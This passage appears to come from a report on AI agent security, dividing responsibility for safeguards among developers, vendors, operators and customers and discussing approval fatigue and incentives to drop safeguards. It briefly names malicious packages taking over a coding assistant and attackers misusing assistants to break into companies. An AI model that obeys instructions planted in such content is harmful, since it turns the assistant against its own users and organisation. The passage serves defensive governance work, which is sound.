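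Some companies need both kinds of protection for the same product. The provider of a coding assistant should stop malicious packages from taking over the assistant and criminals from using it to break into companies. The first problem is about where an instruction came from. In the second, the instruction comes from the user, so the provider has to judge the user's purpose.

### Who is responsible

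For an organisation's own assistant, the joint guidance makes developers responsible for designing the controls, such as separate identities for agents and points where a person can intervene. Vendors and operators share responsibility for deploying and running the agent safely, which includes limiting its privileges and monitoring it. Under the guidance, organisations should also settle in advance who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assigns much of the work to the customer's security team, which must verify on whose behalf an agent is acting and keep it within permitted bounds. The paper also notes that a valid login doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

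This division of responsibility is reasonable as long as each party can do its part. A customer can decide whether an assistant may read the payroll files, but only the developer can make it ask before it saves a memory. It is unfair to blame an employee who gets forty approval requests a day for approving a harmful one, especially if the request didn't show where the data was going. Without an agreed division, companies can pass responsibility to others, as several did in their replies to the HalluSquatting researchers.

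When an attacker uses a public model service, the provider has the most control. Its customers are responsible for protecting their API keys, and the victim is responsible for protecting its own computers and network. If the attacker runs a model privately, only the victim's defences are left.

The people who decide whether to use a safeguard aren't always the ones harmed by its absence. A provider that adds a login or an approval step may lose customers to a competitor without one, while the harm from leaving it out falls mostly on others. Inside a company, an employee who switches off approval requests saves time every day, and the security team deals with the consequences. Safe default settings help because they protect people who never change their settings.
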